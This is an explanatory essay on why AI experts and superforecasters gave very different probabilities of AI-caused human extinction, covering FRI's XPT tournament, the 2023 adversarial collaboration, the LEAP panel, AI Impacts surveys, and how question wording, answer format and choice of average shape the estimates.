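# Competing explanations for the gap between AI experts and superforecasters on AI extinction risk

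## Who was asked about AI extinction, and what they answered

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, ran a forecasting exercise called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. Among other things, participants estimated the probability that artificial intelligence would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

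FRI had hoped to narrow such differences. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and let the two groups converge. The two groups mostly did not converge. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the AI experts had started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end, the gap had halved from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on even this change. In the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that four months of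 discussion had not materially moved either side.

Choosing which group's forecasts to use can settle practical questions. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger of engineered pandemics, on which XPT experts and superforecasters also disagreed. He found that the case for speeding up science looked quite different depending on whose extinction forecasts he used.

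### The superforecasters and the experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who now helps to run FRI. In his Good Judgment Project, part of a series of government-funded forecasting tournaments, ordinary people answered questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, or whether protests would break out in a country. Some of them were strikingly accurate over a year or two, and later research suggests that they stay accurate on such questions. They earned the label for their accuracy on short-run, mostly geopolitical and economic questions, not for expertise in AI. Hadshar notes in FRI's post on the AI results that there is limited evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects or to forecasts reaching decades ahead.

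The domain experts in the XPT were people the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk. FRI wrote to people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, asked its professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and received about 500 applications. Research assistants sorted the applicants by field. According to a footnote from the original report, quoted in a reader's comment on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, two analysts separately judged each applicant's publications and work history, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. Karger acknowledged that this produced a convenience sample made up of people who wanted to spend four months on such a project, many of them with ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction risk as a priority. Their median therefore can't be taken as the view of AI researchers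 in general.

Two FRI posts give different participant counts. Hadshar's lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams's lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's figures must be correct, because Hadshar's own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

The 80 experts included specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and climate as well as AI, and the 3% is the median answer of only 29 AI experts. With a group that small, recruiting a few different people might have shifted the median noticeably. The Forecasting Research Institute has since gathered more evidence from other people. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why, and its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly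 since 2025.

### How the tournament worked

Every participant had to forecast the main extinction and catastrophe questions, plus a random share of the 45 shorter-run questions, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. They made their first forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters and experts in teams with other experts. Later it merged the teams so the two groups argued directly, and finally it showed each team what other teams had concluded. Participants could revise their forecasts after each step.

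Participants also had to write rationales for their forecasts, and each team compiled a wiki with the best arguments for its median forecast and for the higher and lower figures it found plausible. Karger put the total at more than five million words. Some exchanges were unproductive. He recalled experts who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of existential risks, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that the other side had missed, and a forecast changed.

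FRI offered money for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and cash prizes to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. Questions about 2100 will resolve too late for such payments, so on the long-run questions FRI also rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. The 3% and 0.38% figures are the participants' own beliefs, which FRI did not directly reward. Clancy reports that people typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. A commenter on FRI's announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which makes the small change between first and last forecasts even harder to interpret.

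### What counted as extinction

Karger and his colleagues spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction. In the XPT, AI extinction means that AI causes human extinction or reduces the world population below 5,000. AI catastrophe means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which is more than 800 million people at today's population.

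A disaster that left 10,000 survivors would thus count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. A future in which AI systems ran the world and billions of people lived on with no say in it would count as neither. Ord's broader term, existential catastrophe, would cover such a future, since he defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Other studies define existential catastrophe differently, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the XPT's.

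For catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Put next to the extinction medians, these give a rough idea of where the disagreement lies. The experts' figure for extinction is a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth. So the groups were nearly sixfold apart on whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, and not very far apart on how often such an event would go on to kill almost everyone. (The calculation is only indicative. It assumes that extinction would come quickly enough to count as a catastrophe too, and a ratio of two medians need not match the ratio that a typical participant had in mind.)

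### Medians, odds, reference classes and priors

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order. If five people put a risk at 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1%, while the average is over 9% because of the single 40% answer. FRI reports medians for this reason, though a median doesn't show how much the members of a group disagree.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A horse with a 20% chance of winning has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The experts' 3% is odds of about 1 to 32, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 to 262. Small probabilities are easier to compare as odds, and easier still on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), where multiplying the odds by a given number always covers the same distance.

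A reference class is a set of past cases that seem similar enough to the present one to learn from, and the base rate is how often the event happened among them. Forecasters can estimate the chance that an American will die by lightning next year from the number who did in previous years. Karger contrasted lightning deaths with AI extinction, for which no such record exists. Forecasters have to decide what AI resembles, and they can disagree about that before they look at any facts about AI.

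A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence. For example, when two neighbours find a garden gate open, the one whose shed was burgled last year suspects a burglar, and the other blames the wind.

Priors matter here because people who start from different probabilities can agree entirely on what new evidence means and get no closer to one another. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, evidence multiplies the odds a person already holds. Suppose both groups learned of a finding that they agreed was five times as likely in a world heading for AI extinction as in a world that was not. The experts' odds would rise from 1:32 to 5:32, a probability of about 13%. The superforecasters' odds would rise from 1:262 to 5:262, or about 2%. The experts' odds would still be about eight times the superforecasters', and the gap in percentage points would be wider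 than before.

### What might explain the gap

The main candidates are these:

- People handle tiny probabilities badly, and the wording of a question or the format of the answer can push the two groups' numbers in different directions.
- No one will ever face a reckoning for a forecast about extinction in 2100, so a participant has less reason to be careful or candid.
- People who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its risks.
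- Experts and superforecasters each talk mostly among themselves, and take agreement within the group for independent confirmation.
- AI experts know things about the technology that superforecasters do not.
- Participants who had dozens of questions to answer may not have spent long enough on AI for the arguments to sink in.
- Superforecasters lean on base rates and presume that the world will go on changing slowly, while experts reason more from what advanced AI might be able to do.

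If question wording or missing incentives produce the gap between experts and superforecasters, their estimates are poor measures of what they believe, and the two groups may disagree less, or more, than the estimates suggest. *Is it so much to ask*, a forum post about the lack of reliable risk estimates, mentions forecasters who joked about betting low on existential questions because nobody will score them if everyone is dead. A low estimate given for that reason would reflect the forecaster's strategy for scoring well rather than how safe they feel.

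If the cause is ignorance or too little time, one group has instead made a mistake that it could in principle correct. Self-selection and closed communities also count against a group's estimate, but less directly, because a group with one-sided membership can still be right. The evidence often fits more than one of these accounts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to learn about it, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

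Two careful people can both reason well and still end up a factor of eight apart if one starts from the record of past technologies and the other from the prospect of machines more capable than people, though one of them will be further from the truth. Karger and colleagues take a less charitable view of the participants. They call the standstill puzzling if participants were methodically weighing evidence as Bayesians, and it would be, because a competent opponent's opinion is itself evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, in a domain where embarrassing feedback was decades away. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

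Several causes can operate at once, and their effects on the odds multiply. Three causes that each doubled the experts' odds relative to the superforecasters' would together produce the whole eightfold gap, so an explanation that accounts for only a doubling can still be right about part of it. One cause can also partly hide another. A sixteenfold difference in starting points, halved by something else, would produce the same eightfold gap.

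### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Some of these explanations may account for a group's views without showing whether those views are correct. Even if experts worry about AI because worried people become experts, their worry may be justified, just as a woman who became a cardiologist because her father died of a heart attack may be right about her patients' hearts. Similarly, superforecasters' habit of starting from base rates may explain their low numbers without making those numbers correct.

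Such an explanation can reduce how much the belief counts as evidence for other people, but it doesn't change the risk itself. If members of a group would have held their view whether or not it was true, their belief is little evidence to an outsider, and twenty people who all took their estimate from one book add little to the evidence in the book. To learn whether the risk is nearer 3% or 0.38%, an outsider has to examine the arguments about AI or find out which group forecasts better. The record so far is not much help in deciding which group is better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers the first 38 XPT questions with known outcomes, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk that participant saw.

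## How large the gap is

The eightfold difference applies only to extinction by 2100. XPT participants also forecast extinction by 2030 and by 2050, and AI catastrophe by each of the three dates. The AI experts' median was higher every time, by a factor of between just under six and 200. The medians below come from Hadshar, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Outcome | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points | Gap in natural log-odds |
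|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.07 | 3.6 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.62 | 2.1 |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 | 0.34 | 3.6 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 | 4.27 | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 | 9.87 | 1.8 |

### Points, ratios and log-odds

The median expert put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap of 2.62 percentage points. This difference matters for cost-benefit analysis because, in a population of eight billion, it amounts to about 210 million expected deaths.

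The factor of eight comes from dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters'. A safety measure that removed a tenth of the risk would lower the chance of extinction by eight times as much on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters'.

On the log-odds scale, the experts are at about −3.48 and the superforecasters at −5.57, a difference of 2.1. Because evidence multiplies odds, a superforecaster at the median would need evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't to reach the experts' figure. Three independent findings, each twice as likely if AI will cause extinction, would be enough. For small probabilities, the log-odds gap is close to the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, but the two measures differ more when one side's probability is large.

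### The gap by 2030, 2050 and 2100

As the forecast horizon lengthens from 2030 to 2100, the ratio of the experts' median extinction risk to the superforecasters' falls from 200 to 37 to 8, while the difference grows from 0.02 to 1.07 to 2.62 percentage points. The ratio falls because the superforecasters' median starts far lower and rises 3,800-fold, compared with 150-fold for the experts. The difference grows because the experts' median still rises by more percentage points.

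The choice of measure determines whether the gap is larger for the near or distant future. In practical terms, the 2030 gap is tiny because both groups thought extinction by then was very unlikely.

The ratio of 200 also depends on a superforecaster median of one in a million, a probability few people can confidently distinguish from one in a hundred thousand.

The superforecasters saw less risk than the experts and also put nearly all of it after 2050. Their median estimate of extinction risk by 2050 is only 8% of their median for 2100, compared with 37% for the experts. These ratios are rough, because the person with the median estimate for one date may not have the median estimate for the other.

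In a questionnaire after the tournament, participants gave forecasts on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The 23 experts who answered put the probability of human extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while the 78 superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. Extending the horizon by a century cut the ratio between the two groups' forecasts from 6 to a little over 2, and this time the difference also shrank, from five percentage points to four. Some of the disagreement about 2100 therefore seems to be about how soon the danger comes.

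The groups were closer still on which risk should get the most resources, despite the eightfold difference in their probability estimates. Hadshar reports that FRI asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion among different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the later survey the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk than to AI.

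### Disagreement inside each group

The individual answers FRI published differ much more than the medians do. For AI extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. About half of the superforecasters' answers are clumped near zero on an ordinary chart, but a logarithmic chart shows that they differ by many factors of ten. At least a tenth of the superforecasters put the risk below one in five million.

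The AI experts' answers to this question were less scattered. Two of the 29 experts gave answers far below everyone else's, and the other 27 ranged fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their answers for extinction by 2030 were much more spread out, spanning around ten orders of magnitude.

The experts' forecasts were so spread out that the two groups overlap considerably. If those 27 experts were evenly spaced, about five would fall below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Adding the two very low answers makes seven, or roughly a quarter of the experts, compared with half of the superforecasters by definition. This estimate is crude, but Hadshar's figures confirm that at least three experts were below 0.38%, because the five who were best at predicting other participants' answers had a median of 0.24%. Those five were picked for that skill,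 so they can't be taken as representative of AI experts generally. Even though the difference between the groups is large, someone's group is therefore a poor predictor of their own forecast.

The medians also depend on who answered. Among the 21 experts who both gave an extinction forecast and filled in the later questionnaire, the tournament median was 2% rather than 3%. Among the 78 superforecasters who did both, it was 0.225% rather than 0.38%. Losing a few people lowered both medians by a third or more, but the ratio between them only rose from about eight to nine. This is some reason to trust the ratio more than either median.

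### Medians and means

The medians don't show this spread. If the 14 experts with the highest estimates had all answered 99%, the experts' median would still have been 3%.

Means have the opposite problem, because one high answer can raise them a lot. The highest superforecaster answer for extinction by 2030 was 10%. If the other 87 superforecasters had all answered zero, the group's mean would still have been 0.11%, over a thousand times its actual median and well above the experts' median of 0.02%. In the experts' forecasts for 2100, the even spread described above would give a mean of about 13%, more than four times the median.

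There is still a case for using means. Someone who thought every participant equally likely to be right would adopt the mean forecast, which is higher than the median in both groups. The mean, though, is determined almost entirely by a handful of the most alarmed participants. Averaging on a logarithmic scale would reduce their influence, but it doesn't work here because some participants answered zero, and a single zero makes that kind of average zero.

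Each median is most safely read as the forecast of a typical member of the group, not as a probability the whole group would endorse.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

People discussing this subject often cite a much larger gap, 20% against 0.12%. It comes from the adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants. The concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were domain experts.

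Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. They forecast the probability of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

The concerned group's median forecast for such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by only 8% in log-odds, from 5.8 to 5.3. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited an outside development, the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

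FRI chose these people for disagreeing strongly, so the closing ratio of 167 is not an estimate of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters in general. Selection seems to have widened the gap at both ends. The concerned group's final forecast was nearly seven times the XPT experts' median for extinction, and the skeptics' was about a third of the XPT superforecasters' median, although this study's broader definition should have raised both figures. Two of the skeptics were also domain experts, so the groups were not divided strictly by profession.

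The size of the gap also depended heavily on the question. When FRI asked about an event before 2100 that would kill more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were 32% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics, a ratio of 32 instead of 167. When it asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. Because that question changed both the horizon and the outcomes, the near-agreement can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone, but it does fit the XPT pattern, in which the ratio falls as the horizon lengthens.

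Some of the skeptics objected to the idea that they were unworried. One wrote that a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying were both "too damn high" and warranted the same policy response.

### The gap in 2026

FRI's newer evidence comes from LEAP, a survey with a new set of questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its respondents as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The mix of experts differs from the XPT's. Of the 277 experts who took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry, while 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at think tanks.

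The ninth wave (May 19 to June 10, 2026) included a question similar to the XPT's on AI catastrophe. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' medians as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The XPT's AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% in 2022.

LEAP's figures for the two later dates are less than half the XPT's. The change in who was answering explains this at least as well as experts becoming less worried. Many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, and a panel with as many economists and policy researchers as LEAP's might well have given lower numbers in 2022 too. The 2030 figures even suggest more worry, because LEAP's experts gave almost the same probability as the XPT's, but for four and a half years instead of eight, which implies a higher risk per year.

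The text of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which presents the wave's main results, gives catastrophe medians only for the experts, so it doesn't show how far apart the two groups now are on that question. It does compare them on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, higher than the experts' 62%, which reverses the usual order. The public's median was 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035.

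The reversal suggests that superforecasters and AI experts disagree mostly about how far the harm from AI would go. Superforecasters don't simply expect AI to be harmless. A person can think that fifty deaths are likely and that 800 million are close to impossible.

AI researchers outside FRI's panels tend to give higher figures. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, reports on a December 2024 survey, apparently the latest in a series by the research group AI Impacts. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. The median is twice the LEAP experts' median for catastrophe by 2100, but disempowerment doesn't have to kill anyone, so the same person could consistently give both answers. Superforecasters didn't answer the same question, so the survey is evidence only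 about the experts' side of the gap.

It is therefore unknown whether the gap has narrowed since 2022. If superforecasters still put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, the LEAP experts' 5% would be a little over twice their figure, down from nearly six times in the XPT, but most of that fall could come from LEAP surveying different experts. Superforecasters' views have probably changed too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that both groups came to expect a larger impact from AI between LEAP's first and eighth waves, and that superforecasters shifted more. In the first wave, superforecasters most often thought AI was likeliest to be the technology of the decade. By the eighth, they most often thought it was likeliest to be the technology of the century. A technology can be that important without killing a tenth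 of humanity, so this shift alone doesn't show whether their estimate of catastrophe has risen, or by how much.

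## Question wording and answer format

AI researchers gave a median of 10% in the December 2024 survey, and LEAP's experts gave 5% in 2026. The two surveys described different events, so the figures alone don't show which group is more worried. Estimates also depend on the answer format and on how people interpret the question.

These effects make it hard to compare surveys, but they seem less likely to explain the gap within the XPT, where experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same format. Wording can create a gap only if the two groups react to it differently. A wording that doubled everyone's estimate, for example, would still have left the experts' median at eight times the superforecasters'.

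### The event in the question

The XPT's definition of extinction is strict, with a cut-off of 5,000 survivors. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on the 2023 adversarial collaboration, instead used "existential catastrophe", which included both extinction and a collapse in which the world population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Including such a collapse probably raised the estimates only a little, because it is so close to extinction.

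AI Impacts asks about a much broader outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment need not kill anyone, so this question could cover a future that the XPT would count as neither extinction nor catastrophe.

AI Impacts has also tested the effect of smaller changes in wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents saw one of three similar questions about extinction or disempowerment, two of which AI Impacts had used in 2022.

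| Cause of extinction or disempowerment named in the question | Survey | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

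The answers about loss of control are too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median was twice as high in both years. This is unlikely to be chance, because the difference between the two means in 2023 is about 2.7 times its standard error. Naming a particular route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made much less difference. It lowered the mean by under two points, which could be chance, and didn't change the median. Perhaps most researchers already had this century in mind or paid little attention to the deadline.

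A median of 10%, such as the one Hanania reports for December 2024, can suggest different trends depending on which 2023 survey question it is compared with. Researchers' worry seems to have doubled in a year if the comparison is with the 5% median from 2023, but seems unchanged if it is with the loss-of-control question from the same survey.

Changing a question's threshold for disaster can affect forecasts far more than changing the cause it specifies. In MIT's 2026 study *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk by the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. On average they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra precautions. LEAP's experts gave AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030.

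The two panels may not disagree much. MIT's definition of a catastrophic outcome covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. The XPT's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths as MIT's first criterion, while MIT's other two criteria don't require any. The MIT figures are also means, while LEAP's is a median. A simple report that experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within five years leaves out both the definition and the type of average.

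The gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on which event they are asked about. On LEAP's question about a much smaller disaster, superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts. The groups' forecasts are also closer when the question does not specify AI as the cause. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's experts put human extinction from any source by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%, a sixfold difference. For a disaster from any source that killed a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%, only about a twofold difference. The gap varies across these questions because they ask about different events, not because of how they are worded.

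### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most striking evidence that format matters comes from a public survey FRI ran alongside the tournament. In it, 912 college graduates gave their estimates as percentages, as the experts and superforecasters had. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the AI experts' 3%.

In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample about the same risks in a different format. It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10,000,000). It then asked them to give each risk a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

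A probability of 5% is 1 in 20, so the estimate for extinction from all causes had fallen by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000. Both are close to six orders of magnitude. (People often call the second format "odds", although 1 in X is strictly a probability. For numbers this small the two are almost the same.)

Part of the explanation is probably anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen or have in mind. Most percentages people see in daily life, such as the chance of rain or of a candidate winning an election, are between 1% and 99%. Someone who thinks AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely therefore picks a number in that range that sounds extremely unlikely, such as 1% or 2%. Odds written as "1 in X" are often about lotteries or freak accidents, where an extremely unlikely event has odds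 more like one in a million, so 1 in 50 sounds alarming even though it equals 2%.

Rounding biases answers in the same direction. Suppose a person believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 but thinks in whole percentages. The nearest choices are 0%, which means extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times what they believe. A person reluctant to call extinction impossible will pick 1%.

Tiny probabilities also have no natural zero point. On a percentage scale, 0.01% and 0.00001% both look like zero, although one is a thousand times the other. *The Improbability Scale* makes the difference visible by replacing a probability p with −log₁₀(p), so that a certain event scores 0 and each extra point means ten times less likely. Rolling a 7 with two dice scores 0.8, having a birthday tomorrow 2.6, being struck by lightning within a year 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot 8.1. The scale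 has no upper end, and an impossible event would score infinity. Someone who thinks a risk is "basically zero" therefore still has to choose a score, with very little to guide them.

On this scale, the XPT's AI experts are at 1.5 and the superforecasters at 2.4, a gap of 0.9. When FRI changed the way it asked the question, the public moved from 1.7 to 7.5, a shift more than six times as large as that gap.

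The lower numbers aren't necessarily the true ones. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and the examples may account for much of the difference. Those about lightning and presidents gave respondents several very small numbers to use as anchors. Earlier experiments on risk perception found that comparison risks mostly reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but don't remove the effect of the scale itself. Taken literally, the new answers also imply that the median respondent thought AI extinction this century was three times less likely than a random baby growing up to be president, a conclusion few people can have reached by thinking about AI.

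The 1-in-X format also has a known defect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers who compare a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance may think the second is more likely because its number is larger. A respondent who made the same mistake when filling in X would have entered a larger number to express more worry, and so lowered the median. The paper suggests using "expected frequencies" for probabilities below 1%, which give the number of cases out of a fixed total such as 10,000. It also advises giving the same figure in more than one format.

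In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, FRI describes a more basic problem. People mostly ignore very unlikely events and treat their probability as zero, but they give such an event too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. FRI calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because asking for the estimate changes it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

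### What people think the question means

People can misread even a clear question in a sensible format, whether they are answering it or reporting the answers. FRI made this kind of mistake in LEAP's first report.

LEAP described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so FRI planned to have the panel judge in December 2030. It asked its panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario, and the report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress.

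An expert's forecast of a scenario's vote share is not enough to work out how likely they think the scenario is to win. An expert who was certain that the outcome in 2030 would be unclear, with 23% of the panel choosing "rapid" and everyone else choosing another scenario, would answer 23% while thinking the rapid scenario had almost no chance of winning. Another expert might see an 80% chance that 5% of panelists choose "rapid" and a 20% chance that 95% do. The average of those vote shares is also 23%, but this expert gives the rapid scenario a one in five chance of winning. If they reported the most likely vote share instead of the average, they would answer 5%.

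After readers pointed this out, FRI corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say the world is closest to the rapid scenario.

The same mistake would have been harder to make with the XPT's extinction figures, because FRI collected participants' own beliefs separately from their predictions of one another's answers. But other misreadings are possible, and some seem to have affected AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should not be 69 years apart. Respondents may have pictured companies replacing their staff, although the question told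 them to consider only feasibility.

Misreadings could also affect how experts and skeptics of AI risk compare. In the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked by what year AI would have replaced humans as the main influence on the course of events. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. A reader of their post wondered whether the question covered people who hand decisions to AI advisers that faithfully represent them, or people who gradually turn themselves into artificial minds. Two participants with identical expectations could give very different dates if only one of them counted such cases.

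Ambiguous wording can hide a disagreement as well as create one. The skeptics and the concerned group both thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. Karger suspected that they might have agreed less closely than this suggests, because the skeptics may have imagined a much less dramatic change from the same wording.

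Experts and superforecasters may have read "extinction" differently. The same commenter largely shared the concerned group's view of how likely an extremely bad outcome was, but thought actual extinction about five times less likely. If the XPT's experts skipped over the definition and gave their probability of things going terribly wrong, while superforecasters took the definition literally, this difference in interpretation could explain a large part of the eightfold gap. The experts' other answers give some reason to doubt this. Their median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was four times their median for extinction, so most of them evidently distinguished between the two. Some may still have counted a permanent loss of control as extinction.

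### Whether wording could produce the gap

The format probably affected the XPT's participants less than it affected the public. Many experts had settled views about AI risk before the tournament, and superforecasters have years of practice with probabilities. Both groups also spent months debating their estimates, whereas the public filled in a form. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training might similarly make AI researchers less sensitive to the format. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, and take this as a sign that seeing more examples of rare events wouldn't make those estimates fall sharply. This last argument is weaker, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it.

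An effect far smaller than the one on the public's estimates could still close the gap between experts and superforecasters. If switching to the 1 in X format cut the experts' estimates by a factor of ten thousand and the superforecasters' by a factor of a thousand, the experts' median would fall to 0.0003% and the superforecasters' to 0.00038%.

The known format effects on AI researchers are much smaller than that. Besides the extinction questions, Grace and colleagues had respondents divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at everything. The mean share for "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% on the three direct questions. In 2022 the share was 14%, much closer to the direct questions, so this effect may not be stable. Format also affected forecasts of when such machines would arrive. Researchers who gave probabilities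 for fixed years reached even odds 34 years out, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities reached them 17 years out. These effects, like the one from the loss-of-control wording, are about a factor of two. If the format had doubled the experts' answers in the XPT and had no effect on the superforecasters', the gap would still be fourfold. However, none of these tests used 1 in X, so they can't show how AI researchers would respond to it.

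Rounding to whole percentages is also a poor explanation for the experts' 3%. Their forecasts for extinction by 2030 spanned around ten orders of magnitude, so experts were willing to write very small decimals when they thought a risk was that low.

The answer format is least likely to explain the highest estimates. An expert who puts extinction at 30% isn't trying to express "extremely unlikely" as a number. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group still had a median of 20% after eight weeks of argument with people who were close to 0.1%, so they probably understood what 20% means.

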